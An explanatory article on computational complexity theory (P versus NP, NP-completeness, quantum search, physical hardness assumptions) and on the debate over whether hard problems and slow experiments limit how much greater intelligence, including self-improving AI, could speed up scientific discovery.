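# Limits to scientific discovery by greater intelligence: hard computational problems and slow experiments

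## What is a computationally hard problem, and what has it to do with discovery?

Scientific discovery takes calculation, instruments, samples and waiting as well as thought. Researchers who study the limits to scientific discovery by greater intelligence ask how much faster science would go if people or machines became far better at thinking, while nature and the laws of computation stayed the same. The debate is mainly about two constraints. Some problems seem to need computations too large for any plausible machine to finish, and some experiments take time that better thinking cannot shorten. The first constraint is studied in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science concerned with how much time, memory and other resources a problem requires.

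Complexity theory measures a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with n, the size of the input, such as the number of digits in a number or of towns on a map. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about n² steps. The reverse task, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors, takes far more. According to *The Limits of Quantum Computers* (2008), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the number of steps in the best method known for ordinary computers grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of n. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n (polynomial growth), and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does.

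### P, NP and the travelling salesman

P, short for "polynomial time", is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve efficiently in this sense. One example is deciding whether a driver can get from every town on a road map to every other town.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check efficiently once it is given a solution. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial" as people often assume. In the standard example, the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has a list of n cities, the distances between them and a limit on his mileage, and he wants to know whether some round trip visits every city once and stays within the limit. If someone gives him a route, he can check it by adding up n distances. But to find one himself, he has many routes to search, since thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10³⁰ different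 round trips. Some methods are much faster than trying them all, but the running time of every known method that always gives the right answer still grows exponentially with n. If the answer is "no", nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that would prove it in every case.

Every problem in P is also in NP, since anyone who can solve a problem quickly can check an answer quickly. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

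The question is so broad because of a technique called reduction, a fast recipe that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, one problem is to decide whether a round tour of some islands can visit each island exactly once, travelling only by bridge. This becomes a salesman's problem if we treat each of the n islands as a city, with a distance of 1 between two cities if a bridge connects them directly and 2 if none does. The salesman's question is then whether a round trip through all the cities can have a total length of at most n. The trip has n legs, so it can stay within that limit only if every leg is a bridge. A fast method for the salesman's problem would solve the island problem fast too, so the salesman's problem is at least as hard.

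In the 1970s Stephen Cook, Richard Karp and Leonid Levin discovered that NP contains problems to which every other problem in NP can be reduced. These are called NP-complete. They include the island tour, the salesman's yes-or-no problem, Sudoku on boards of any size, and satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. A fast general method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

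The wider term NP-hard covers any problem at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not it is in NP itself. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard but not in NP, because NP contains only yes-or-no questions. The two versions of the salesman's problem are still closely related. If the distances are whole numbers and the total cannot exceed a billion, about thirty yes-or-no questions, each halving the range of possible lengths, are enough to find the length of the shortest tour.

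### Why a faster machine gains so little

Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, and must search 2ⁿ possibilities at one step each. The search takes about a second for n = 60, two weeks for n = 80, and about 40,000 years for n = 100.

A machine a million times faster could search the possibilities for n = 80 in one second, instead of n = 60, because a million is about 2²⁰. The improvement adds only 20 to n, and the search again takes 40,000 years once n reaches 120. Running many machines side by side also helps little. Even 10²⁰ processors, more than anyone could build, would add only about 66 to n. The millionfold speedup helps much more with a method that takes n² steps. In one second, the old machine could handle an input of size 10⁹ and the new one an input of size 10¹², which is 1,000 times larger.

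A polynomial-time method is not always practical. One that took n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would be useless, while an exponential-time method that took 1.0000001ⁿ steps would be usable for inputs of ordinary size. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, acknowledges this but answers that such methods are rare. Most of the problems in P that people care about have turned out to need n, n² or n³ steps, and most of those outside it need cⁿ steps by any known method, with c well above 1. The dividing line also has a technical justification. A polynomial-time method that uses another as one of its parts still takes polynomial time, and the line stays in the same place for all ordinary computers.

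A second objection, more relevant to science, is that all of this concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of a given size, and the inputs that arise in practice may be much easier. No one has proved that if P ≠ NP, then NP problems must also be hard in the average case, meaning on typical inputs. Heuristics, which are methods that often work well but carry no guarantee, solve many large instances of satisfiability quickly. Aaronson judges in *Reasons to believe* (2006) that they fail on others, such as formulas that encode the factoring of a number.

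Cryptography depends on problems that are hard on average, because a cipher is worthless if only a few of its keys are hard to find. In a 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency, the mathematician John Nash conjectured that for most sufficiently complex ciphers, the mean effort of finding the key grows exponentially with the key's length. In the discussion under *NP-complete Problems and Physics* (Aaronson, 2019), Aaronson responds to people who tell him that modern solvers have made P equal NP "in real life". He asks why they aren't rich from mining Bitcoin, which rewards whoever finds a number that passes an easily checked test. One reader objected that writing the Bitcoin puzzle as a logical formula takes a few million clauses, so even a method with cubic running time would need a great many steps. The Bitcoin example does at least show that success on some families of problems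 does not carry over to all of them.

An approximation is an answer close to the best one, accepted because it is much faster to compute. For some NP-hard problems this helps only up to a point, and theorists know precisely how close to the best answer a fast method can come. In the set cover problem, there are n items and a collection of overlapping groups, and the task is to pick as few groups as possible that together contain every item. The greedy method repeatedly picks the group that covers the most items still missing. Václav Chvátal showed in 1979 that it never uses more than about ln(n) times the smallest possible number of groups, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million items, that is a factor of about 14. Aaronson reports in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* that any efficient method that guaranteed a factor below ln(n) by a fixed percentage, such as 0.9 ln(n), would prove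 that P = NP.

### Gödel's letter and the mechanics of insight

The link between hard problems and discovery is older than the names P and NP. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any mathematical statement is true. Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no such procedure exists. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel raised a more modest question, which Aaronson (2011) reconstructs in modern terms in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. The question is whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a fixed formal system of axioms and rules.

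A computer can determine whether a mathematical statement has a proof of n symbols by testing every string of that length, of which there are about 2ⁿ if the symbols are bits. For n = 1,000, the search would continue long after the last star had burned out. Checking a given proof is easy, however, because each line must follow from earlier lines by a simple rule. The problem is therefore in NP, and it is also NP-complete.

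Gödel asked how much better than brute search a machine could do. He wrote that if the number of steps grew only in proportion to n or n², the consequences would be "of the greatest magnitude". Mathematicians could choose an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no reason to think further about the question. Machines could then completely replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Gödel's question becomes P versus NP if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, rather than only as n or n².

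P versus NP is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Aaronson remarks that anyone who found a practical method for solving NP-complete problems could win all seven prizes, by having a computer search for formal proofs of the other six. He assumes that those proofs exist and are not too long, say no more than 10¹² symbols.

Aaronson's best-known statement, in *Reasons to believe*, applies beyond mathematics. If P equalled NP, he wrote, creative leaps would have no special value, because there would be "no fundamental gap between solving a problem and recognizing the solution once it's found". Anyone who could follow a proof or recognise a good investment strategy could also come up with one. When a reader asked whether hunting for patterns in a network was really as rich as creativity in general, Aaronson replied that it was as rich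 as any creativity whose products a computer can check quickly. He included both proofs and short theories that explain a set of observations. He admitted that Mozart's creativity was harder to describe this way than Gauss's.

His argument about theories relies on compression. With a fast method for solving NP-complete problems, one could find the smallest logical circuit that reproduces a given set of data, such as the human genome or a table of past share prices. A small circuit has to exploit regularities in the data, and someone who knows them can often predict what comes next.

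A program can quickly check whether a proposed formula fits a table of measurements. Checking whether the formula will fit measurements that nobody has made yet, or whether a new drug is safe, requires an experiment. Even P = NP would therefore automate only the part of discovery in which a short computation is enough to recognise success. That part includes almost all of mathematics but little of clinical medicine.

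### A conjecture that nearly everyone accepts

Almost all computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Part of the evidence comes from Circuit-SAT, a version of satisfiability that asks whether some input makes a circuit of logic gates output "true". After half a century of work, nobody has found a general method essentially better than trying all 2ⁿ inputs. Aaronson thinks even a method that took 1.99ⁿ steps would be revolutionary, though it would still be far from polynomial.

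The failure to find a fast method for NP-complete problems is, on its own, weak evidence that none exists, since researchers have also failed to prove that P ≠ NP. Aaronson argues that the first failure is stronger evidence than the second, because theorists understand in some detail why a proof of P ≠ NP should be hard to find, but would struggle to explain why no one had found a fast method if P equalled NP. He adds that P = NP would require several surprising things to be true together, including that factoring is easy and that NP-complete problems are no harder in the worst case than on average.

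The set cover result gives a different kind of evidence that P ≠ NP. One line of research kept improving the guarantees that fast methods can achieve, while another kept extending the range of guarantees that would imply P = NP if a fast method achieved them. The two met at ln(n) without overlapping. Even a slight overlap would have proved that P = NP. Aaronson describes an invisible electric fence between the easy problems and the hard ones. This is probably the most persuasive of the arguments, because such an overlap has had many chances to appear and none has been found.

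There are reasons to be cautious about the orthodox view that P ≠ NP, and some researchers doubt it. Lipton (2014), in *could we have felt evidence for sdp p*, points out that few researchers now try to show P = NP, partly for lack of funding, and that mathematicians have made famous guesses that were wrong by exponential margins. Donald Knuth, the author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, suspects that polynomial-time methods for NP-complete problems exist but that nobody can know them. In a passage in Aaronson's *Introducing some British people to P vs. NP*, Knuth argues that almost all polynomial-time methods are too complicated for any human to understand or any real computer to run. His view has much the same implications for the pace of science as the orthodox one, because scientists can't use a method that no one can find or run.

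### What quantum computers would change

All of the above concerns ordinary computers. A quantum computer stores information in particles that obey quantum mechanics. Describing the joint state of 1,000 such particles takes about 10³⁰⁰ numbers, one for each possible result of measuring them. But as Aaronson explains, measuring the particles yields only one result, at random, and the rest vanish. The machine therefore can't find the right answer just by trying every possible answer at once, as popular accounts often suggest it does. A useful quantum method must make the paths to wrong answers cancel one another, as waves do, and the paths to right answers reinforce one another. Only some problems have a structure that allows this.

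In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method that factors an n-digit number in about n² steps. The best known classical method takes a near-exponential number of steps. A large enough quantum computer would therefore break much of the encryption used on the internet. Factoring is in NP but is not thought to be NP-complete, so Shor's method does not carry over to the travelling salesman problem. Aaronson expects the main use of quantum computers to be simulating quantum physics, which matters to chemistry and materials science.

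For NP-complete problems the known gain is much smaller. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can find one marked item among S possibilities in about √S steps. With a million possibilities, that means around 1,000 steps instead of an average of 500,000. A search of 2ⁿ possibilities would take about 2^(n/2) steps, which is still exponential. No quantum machine comes near 10¹⁸ steps a second, but one that reached that speed would cut the search for n = 100 from 40,000 years to about a thousandth of a second. At n = 200 the search would again take 40,000 years. Grover's method therefore gives a one-time doubling of the largest n that can be searched in a given time, which is much more than the million-fold faster machine added.

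Ingenuity cannot make a quantum search much faster than Grover's method if the search can only propose candidates and test them. Charles Bennett and three colleagues had already proved in 1994 that any such search needs about √S steps. The proof does not cover methods that exploit a problem's structure, so a fast quantum method for NP-complete problems remains conceivable, though most specialists do not expect one. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) says this is partly because NP-complete problems appear to lack the kind of structure that an exponential quantum speedup would need.

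### Hardness as a principle of physics

P versus NP is a question of pure mathematics, and no discovery about the physical world could settle it. Whether a physical device could solve NP-complete problems efficiently is a separate question, and it is the one that matters to anyone who needs the solutions. Aaronson reviews the candidate devices in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), and he tested one of them, soap film, at home. Finding the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points on a plane is NP-hard. According to an old story among computer scientists, soap film forms this network within seconds when someone dips two glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water, because the film settles into the shape of least energy. Two researchers had circulated a paper that inferred P = NP from the soap film's supposed ability to solve the problem.

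Aaronson bought glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap, and tried published test cases with three to seven pegs. The soap film usually formed the best network with three or four pegs, but often did not with more. The same arrangement of pegs gave different networks on different dips, and some of them did not connect all the pegs. When the film missed the best network, it had settled into a state where every small change would raise its energy, although a better state existed, much as a rock stays in a crevice halfway up a mountain. The experiment used too few pegs to establish how the time grows with n, but it shows that nature does not reliably find the optimum.

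Aaronson draws on this and similar cases to propose the NP Hardness Assumption, which says that NP-complete problems are intractable in the physical world, whatever device one builds. He also states a version for a problem of fixed size, which doesn't refer to how difficulty grows. The problem is to decide whether a network of 10⁸ points, with lines between some pairs of them, contains 10⁷ points that all have lines to one another. He assumes that no physical procedure can solve this in general within 10⁸⁰ seconds (the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old) with at least a two-thirds probability of being right.

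The assumption has a mathematical part, which a proof could overturn, and a physical part, which an experiment could overturn. The mathematical part includes P ≠ NP and the conjecture that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently. The physical part is that no mechanism in nature makes blind search exponentially faster. Aaronson compares the assumption to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the gas in a box could gather in one corner, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of particles. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the second law rests on elementary statistics, while his assumption rests on some of the deepest unproved conjectures in mathematics.

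One reason to accept the assumption is that physics that would violate it tends to involve other things that seem impossible. In 1998 Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed that if the equations of quantum mechanics contained a small nonlinear term, quantum computers could solve NP-complete problems efficiently. The same term would allow signals faster than light. Loops in time would also make NP-complete problems efficiently solvable. Some physicists now use the assumption to judge candidate theories of physics. *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems* (2026) counts it against a theory if someone could use the theory to solve an NP-complete problem efficiently. The paper acknowledges that this is largely a postulate about the world and not a theorem.

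A brain is a physical device too, so the assumption covers both human and artificial minds. But it rules out only a procedure that succeeds on every instance of a problem, and scientists work on particular instances.

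## Does computational hardness limit what a smarter mind gains?

Several writers have argued that hard problems will still hold back a smarter mind, because each gain takes much more work than the last. Most of them were thinking of AI that designs better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion", which later writers called the singularity. The best-known objection based on computational hardness is *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, by the novelist Ramez Naam. He had published it and a sequel on Charles Stross's blog by February 2014, and later put an updated version on his own site. His reasoning would apply to any science in which each result takes more work than the one before.

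### If each step up costs more

Naam starts with the problem of calculating how molecules behave. An exact calculation requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and nobody tries this with more than a few electrons. Approximate methods are quicker, but even the fastest and least accurate take a number of steps that grows as N², where N is the size of the system. Computational chemistry is still hard, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when the field began in the 1950s.

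He then supposes, by analogy, that designing a mind of level N takes N² units of work. In the original post he imagined an AI twice as capable as the whole team that built it. If the team's level is 1, the AI's is 2, and the AI does two units of work in the time the team does one. Two units are enough to design a mind of level √2, or about 1.41, so the AI's successor would have about 70% of the AI's ability.

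That figure is hard to accept. The essayist Gwern objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could get a successor with 100% of its ability by copying itself. The example also undercounts the work. A team that built a mind of level 2 must have done four units of work, and the AI would do eight in the same time. That is enough to reach level √8, about 2.83, which is 41% above the AI's own level. Naam's updated version gives similar figures: the first successor is 40% more intelligent, the next gains 19%, and the gains shrink until the AI's intelligence has doubled overall. Each AI's level is then twice the square root of its designer's, so the levels run 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approach 4.

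Other exponents give very different ceilings. Suppose a mind of level N costs Nᵖ units of work, and the team, at level 1, can still build an AI of level 2:

| Exponent p | Level of the AI's first successor | Level at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | none (the level doubles every time) |
| 1.1 | 3.76 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 3.17 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 2.83 |

In the sequel, Naam discusses a graph by one of his readers, Paul Baumbart, in which growth levels off whenever the difficulty of increasing intelligence rises faster than linearly. Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty rises linearly or very close to it. He is right that the curves level off, but "no takeoff" is a poor description of the curve with an exponent of 1.1, which levels off at 2,048 times the ability of the whole team. Even a ceiling of 4 is high, since level 1 is the ability of the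 entire team, not of one person.

Naam answers that an AI is the work of tens or hundreds of thousands of people, counting everyone who contributed to the chips, the photolithography and the metallurgy. He expects that the first smarter-than-human AI will not come close to equalling their combined ability. Under the N² rule, an AI with half its builders' combined ability could not improve on itself at all if it worked alone.

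A smarter AI could work with others and use more powerful machines. The ceilings in the table assume that every generation has the same computing power and time. Naam's graph includes hardware that the AI designs for itself, but he acknowledges that it leaves out hardware that improves for other reasons. If each generation instead has twice as much computing power as the last, and doubling the computing power doubles the work done, the levels in the N² case run 2, 4, 8, 16, with no ceiling. If the work needed to produce a mind doubles with every unit of intelligence, the same growth in computing power adds only about one unit per generation. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective" computing for AI, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They leave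 open whether ability will grow in proportion to it, and so exponentially, or only linearly.

Naam also cites Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, then used those processors to design the next ones. No explosion followed, and the doubling time for performance stayed roughly constant. But a constant doubling time means exponential growth, not a curve that flattens out at 4. Intel could also hire people and build factories along the way, so it is a poor example of a designer with fixed resources.

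The biggest weakness is that no theorem connects the exponent in the chemistry example, where N is the size of a physical system, to the one in the design example, where N is the level of a mind. Hardness proofs show how difficulty grows with the size of an input, and nobody has identified an input whose size is the intelligence of the mind to be designed. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, a sceptic about the singularity, points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale used to measure it. Naam's sequel defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, which settles the scale, but someone still has to measure the exponent.

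Parts of the job are NP-hard. Laying out circuits and managing a computer's memory involve variants of two NP-complete problems, the travelling salesman problem and graph colouring. Engineers have still used heuristics to improve both for decades. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, a friendly rebuttal to Naam, compares the whole question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, a chain of probabilities that nobody knows well enough to multiply.

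### The general argument

Gwern combines Naam's argument with similar ones and fills in the missing steps. In slightly simplified form, the premises are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger ones than other agents do.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly greater reward.
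5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

It follows that an AI which became the best agent would have only small long-term consequences. Gwern adds the assumption that if this is true of each AI, it is true of all of them together. He accepts that the reasoning is valid but considers each of the five premises questionable or false. If any of them is false, the argument fails, although its conclusion might still be true for another reason.

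### Hard in general, easy in the case at hand

There is plenty of evidence that important tasks are NP-hard. Gwern's own list includes training neural networks and proving theorems, and *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) cites a 2021 proof by Arle and Carlson that medical diagnosis and treatment is NP-complete. Doctors still diagnose most of their patients, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case and most patients have common conditions.

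Gwern lists several ways to get by without solving a problem exactly in every case. Programmers can use randomness and accept a small chance of error, which a few repeated runs make smaller than the chance of a cosmic ray disrupting the hardware. They can also use specialised methods. Any method that sorts n items by comparing them needs about n log n steps, but a specialised method can sort whole numbers within a limited range in about n steps. Programmers can also settle for an answer close to the best, or change the problem. For example, warehouse robots navigate less well than human workers, so their owners put white lines or barcodes on the floor. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency has many ways to get at encrypted data without solving the mathematical problem behind the cipher, including stealing keys, intercepting computers in the post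 and planting flaws in software.

Switching to an easier problem helps engineers more than it helps scientists. An engineer who cannot predict how one molecule will behave can often choose another that she can predict. A biologist who wants to know what causes a particular disease does not have that choice. She may be able to measure what she cannot calculate, but then she has to wait for the experiment.

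Aaronson notes that approximation also has limits for many NP problems besides set cover. Some of the hard cases closely resemble scientific reasoning. For example, a Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with probabilities that describe how each depends on others, and people use it to calculate how likely each cause is given the observed effects. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) cites Cooper's 1990 proof that doing this calculation exactly is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby's 1993 proof that it can remain hard even when limited error is allowed. It also cites work by Camara (2022) on a different problem, choosing from a large menu of combinations, which becomes tractable if the choice splits into separate parts.

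A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further than Gwern and argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI or humans can do. Its author reasons that people can exploit some regularity in any particular instance of a hard problem, or avoid having to solve it. One reader replied that regularities and probabilistic shortcuts introduce uncertainty, which accumulates.

Aaronson replies to those who point to success in practice that people don't try the searches they know to be hopeless. Nobody sets a computer to look for a billion-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, or for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia. Both searches would be worth considering if P equalled NP. The problems that people have solved are therefore a biased sample of the problems worth solving. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*,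 Aaronson adds that asking for the optimal solution tends to lead people to the hard instances. When a reader asked how humans manage to do mathematics if it is so hard, he answered that mathematics is "extremely hit-or-miss". Evolution and earlier mathematicians have supplied useful heuristics, and mathematicians rarely care about arbitrary questions.

The first premise therefore holds for many tasks in their general form, but not for many of the instances people face. Nobody knows how often it holds in science, and Aaronson's point about hopeless searches suggests that past successes give too optimistic a picture.

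### How much further a better mind gets

Even if a task is so hard that everyone can solve only small cases, some minds may get much further than others. Aaronson writes that the P versus NP question has no bearing on the differences between humans and machines. To outdo humans, machines would only need heuristics that, though imperfect, are better than "the imperfect heuristics that we picked up from a billion years of evolution". They would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly.

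Gwern also points out that complexity theorists ignore constant factors, which multiply the running time by a fixed amount. In practice, improvements of this kind, such as better code or specialised chips, can make a program thousands of times faster, and a powerful agent can also acquire more machines. Gwern suggests that such gains could double the size of the problems an agent can handle, or increase it tenfold. This is easily true for a method that takes n² steps, but not for a search of 2ⁿ possibilities. In such a search, ten years of the growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate would add only about 33 to n, even if all of it counted as raw speed.

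A better method can help far more than a faster computer. If a new method takes 1.1ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ, the same machine can solve a problem of size about n = 436 in the time it previously needed for n = 60. Greater intelligence would presumably help most by finding such methods, so a faster computer running the old method is a poor model of it. The premise that the best agent gets only slightly further is sound for blind search but unproven for everything else.

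Even the theory of the worst case may be less settled than it looked. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed around 1999, states that in the worst case every method for solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is a version of satisfiability in which each clause has at most three terms. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a method, found by its AI, that would solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. A version of the proof in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, has a slightly weaker bound that would still refute the hypothesis. Hours later Anthropic announced that its own model had reached a nearly identical proof, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy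 łapią się za głowy*.

At the end of October Impagliazzo and Paturi were helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis and told the news agency AFP that he felt "vindicated". In the same interview, published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said he would rather a human had found the proof and could explain the reasoning. If the proof survives review, many researchers will have been wrong about how fast the time needed to solve a standard hard problem has to grow. The new method is still slower than polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. Geekweek expects little practical effect for now because the method would need enormous hardware. Chemists and engineers will keep using their existing solvers for the moment.

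### Beating a rival and finding something out

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, has argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so the people who work on them won't run out of work. Gwern replies that chess and Go are computationally hard in this sense, and that computers now far surpass humans at both. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players, only had to find better moves than its opponent, not the best move in every position.

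In most of Gwern's examples of small advantages with large rewards, the reward depends on doing better than someone else. A horse wins a race by a fraction of a second. An investor who does 1% better than others every year ends up with a fortune. A shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its routes has a major advantage over rivals whose profit margins are only a few percent. But whether a drug works does not depend on how close its inventor's competitors came.

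Scientists do compete for priority and jobs. If one laboratory finds a gene a week before another, it may get all the credit, but other scientists learn about the gene only a week sooner. So although the contest examples are good evidence about who would win markets or wars if some agents were slightly smarter than others, they are poor evidence about how fast science would progress.

Sometimes a slightly better solution is only slightly more useful. Gwern's example of successful approximation is a tour of 1.9 million cities whose length is within 0.05% of the shortest possible, so even a much smarter mind could not shorten it by more than 0.05%. But discovery often depends on crossing a threshold. Suppose the best method can model molecules of up to 55 atoms and the interesting one has 60. Extending the method to 58 atoms would be almost useless, though reaching 60 may be very valuable.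 Knowing a problem's complexity class doesn't help locate such thresholds.

Gwern's comparison of animal brains has more bearing on discovery. A cat has about 760 million neurons, roughly eleven times as many as a mouse, without seeming eleven times as clever. Humans have 86 billion, or 113 times as many as a cat. The return on each extra neuron seems to shrink as brains get larger, yet humans have been to the Moon. This shows that diminishing returns are compatible with enormous effects, but it is weaker evidence that the effects come quickly. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours and no science. Writing, instruments, much larger populations and a very long period of trial and error came before the Moon landings.

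### Whether small gains accumulate

Gwern also uses chess to dispute the premise that slight rewards make little difference in the long run. In 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, had peaked at 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If it had a 94% chance of winning each game, it would have about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

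Small advantages also compound when there is no opponent. Gwern describes careers and intellectual work as a "leaky pipeline", in which output is the product of many factors. Suppose a research project has 20 steps that must all succeed, and a better researcher is 10% more likely to succeed at each. She will complete about 6.7 times as many projects (1.1²⁰). A modest advantage therefore has a large effect on discovery, provided that ability makes a difference at most of the steps.

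Past results also reduce the computation needed for later ones. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) considers agents with a fixed computation budget. Such an agent may reach a target otherwise beyond its budget if it has stored an intermediate result or learned from earlier work how to judge which options are promising. This answer to Naam's ceiling doesn't depend on more hardware, but it helps only where new problems have something in common with old ones.

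*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) attributes the limit to the number of tests rather than the amount of computing. It describes a simulation in which agents choose hypotheses to test, and some findings make further hypotheses available. The more intelligent agents test the productive hypotheses first and reach those findings sooner, so they are ahead at any given moment. But the problem determines how many confirmations the final goal requires, however intelligent the agent is. No agent can finish in less time than that number multiplied by the length of one test. With forty confirmations of six months each, every agent would need at least twenty years.

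The intelligent agents' lead in the simulation looks larger when measured at an early milestone, and it disappears if every agent has to test all the hypotheses, including the bad ones. The paper's bound applies to a fixed set of hypotheses that the agents test one after another. In real research, a clever person sometimes finds another route to the same goal that needs fewer tests, and the simulation doesn't include this possibility.

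Gwern's last reply is that AIs would not be rare. Producing a world-class Go player takes a search among millions of children and fifteen years or more of training, while a trained program can run on as many computers as its owner can pay for. Copies help little with a single search of 2ⁿ possibilities, but they would help much more with the many scientific questions that nobody has had time to work on. A limit on the effect of one AI therefore doesn't imply the same limit on the effect of all of them together, and no hardness theorem rules out this gain from running many copies.

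### A limit that need not be low

None of this means that intelligence has no limit. Gwern claims only that complexity classes "demonstrate that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". To find a real limit, he writes, someone would have to work out in detail how data and computing turn into ability on a range of tasks, and what the agent could achieve with that ability and any further resources it can get. Nobody has yet done this for science as a whole.

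In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, Roman Yampolskiy concedes that undecidable problems, which no procedure can solve in every case, will stay undecidable. But he argues that a machine need not solve them to count as superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level, from an intelligence singularity, in which it becomes infinite in a finite time. An upper bound on intelligence would rule out the singularity, but it would rule out the explosion only if the bound were not far above the human level. Genewein and colleagues add that growth in finite natural systems usually slows down long before it approaches infinity.

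No one knows how far above human intelligence the bound lies. The Idle Words talk *Superintelligence* allows that the smartest possible mind may be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as people, and the hardness theorems are compatible with either figure.

In the comments on *10 quick takes about AGI*, one reader asked whether intelligence must ultimately rely on trying out possible answers, as evolution does. The author expected that some ciphers would defeat even a superintelligence, and thought it plausible that nanotechnology would take some trial and error. But he pointed out that people have designed engines and computer processors without trying every possible design, and that evolution produced neither in billions of years. Scientific problems lie somewhere between ciphers and engines. Cryptographers carefully remove any pattern that a codebreaker could use, whereas the laws of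 nature that physicists have found so far are full of patterns. That gives some hope that clever minds can find more of them, but does not guarantee that the next law can be worked out from the data with reasonable effort.

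## Is finding the theory that fits the data itself a hard problem?

Scientists often have to infer the laws or causes that produced their measurements. Theorists have proved that several versions of this task are NP-hard, even with perfect data. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can solve these versions for every possible set of data, though one might still succeed on the data found in nature. How much such a theorem matters to science depends on what the scientist starts with, what she has to find, and what the proof assumes.

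### Equations, quantum models and formulas

Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, imagine an experimenter who has the best data anyone could collect, a set of complete snapshots of how a system evolves. Each snapshot is a matrix E that turns any starting state into the state at a later time. She has to find the equation that governs the system, dp/dt = Lp, where p lists the probabilities of the system's possible states and the matrix L determines how they change. For a snapshot taken after one unit of time, E = e^L. The system may be noisy, but L must not change over time.

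To recover L, the experimenter has to take the logarithm of E, and a matrix can have infinitely many logarithms. Similarly, someone who sees a clock's minute hand at twelve and later at three can't tell whether it made a quarter turn or a quarter turn plus several whole ones. A large system can have many components that turn like this, and the experimenter must choose a whole number of turns for each. Some combinations give an L that would lead to negative probabilities, so she needs one that does not. Cubitt and colleagues construct snapshots in which each number can only be 0 or 1, and in which avoiding negative probabilities requires that exactly one component in certain groups of three made the extra turn. These requirements act like the clauses of a satisfiability problem, which makes finding L NP-hard. The proof works for both classical and quantum systems, and it allows for some measurement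 error.

For small systems this hardly matters. Trying every combination always finds the right equation, and this was practical for all the quantum experiments of this kind done by 2010. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that for large systems the task is intractable however much data the experimenter has. But the timing of the data also matters. If she can take a snapshot before any component has had time for half a turn, only one candidate for L remains, so she doesn't need to search. She then needs a more precise instrument, because less has changed, but she avoids an exponential computation.

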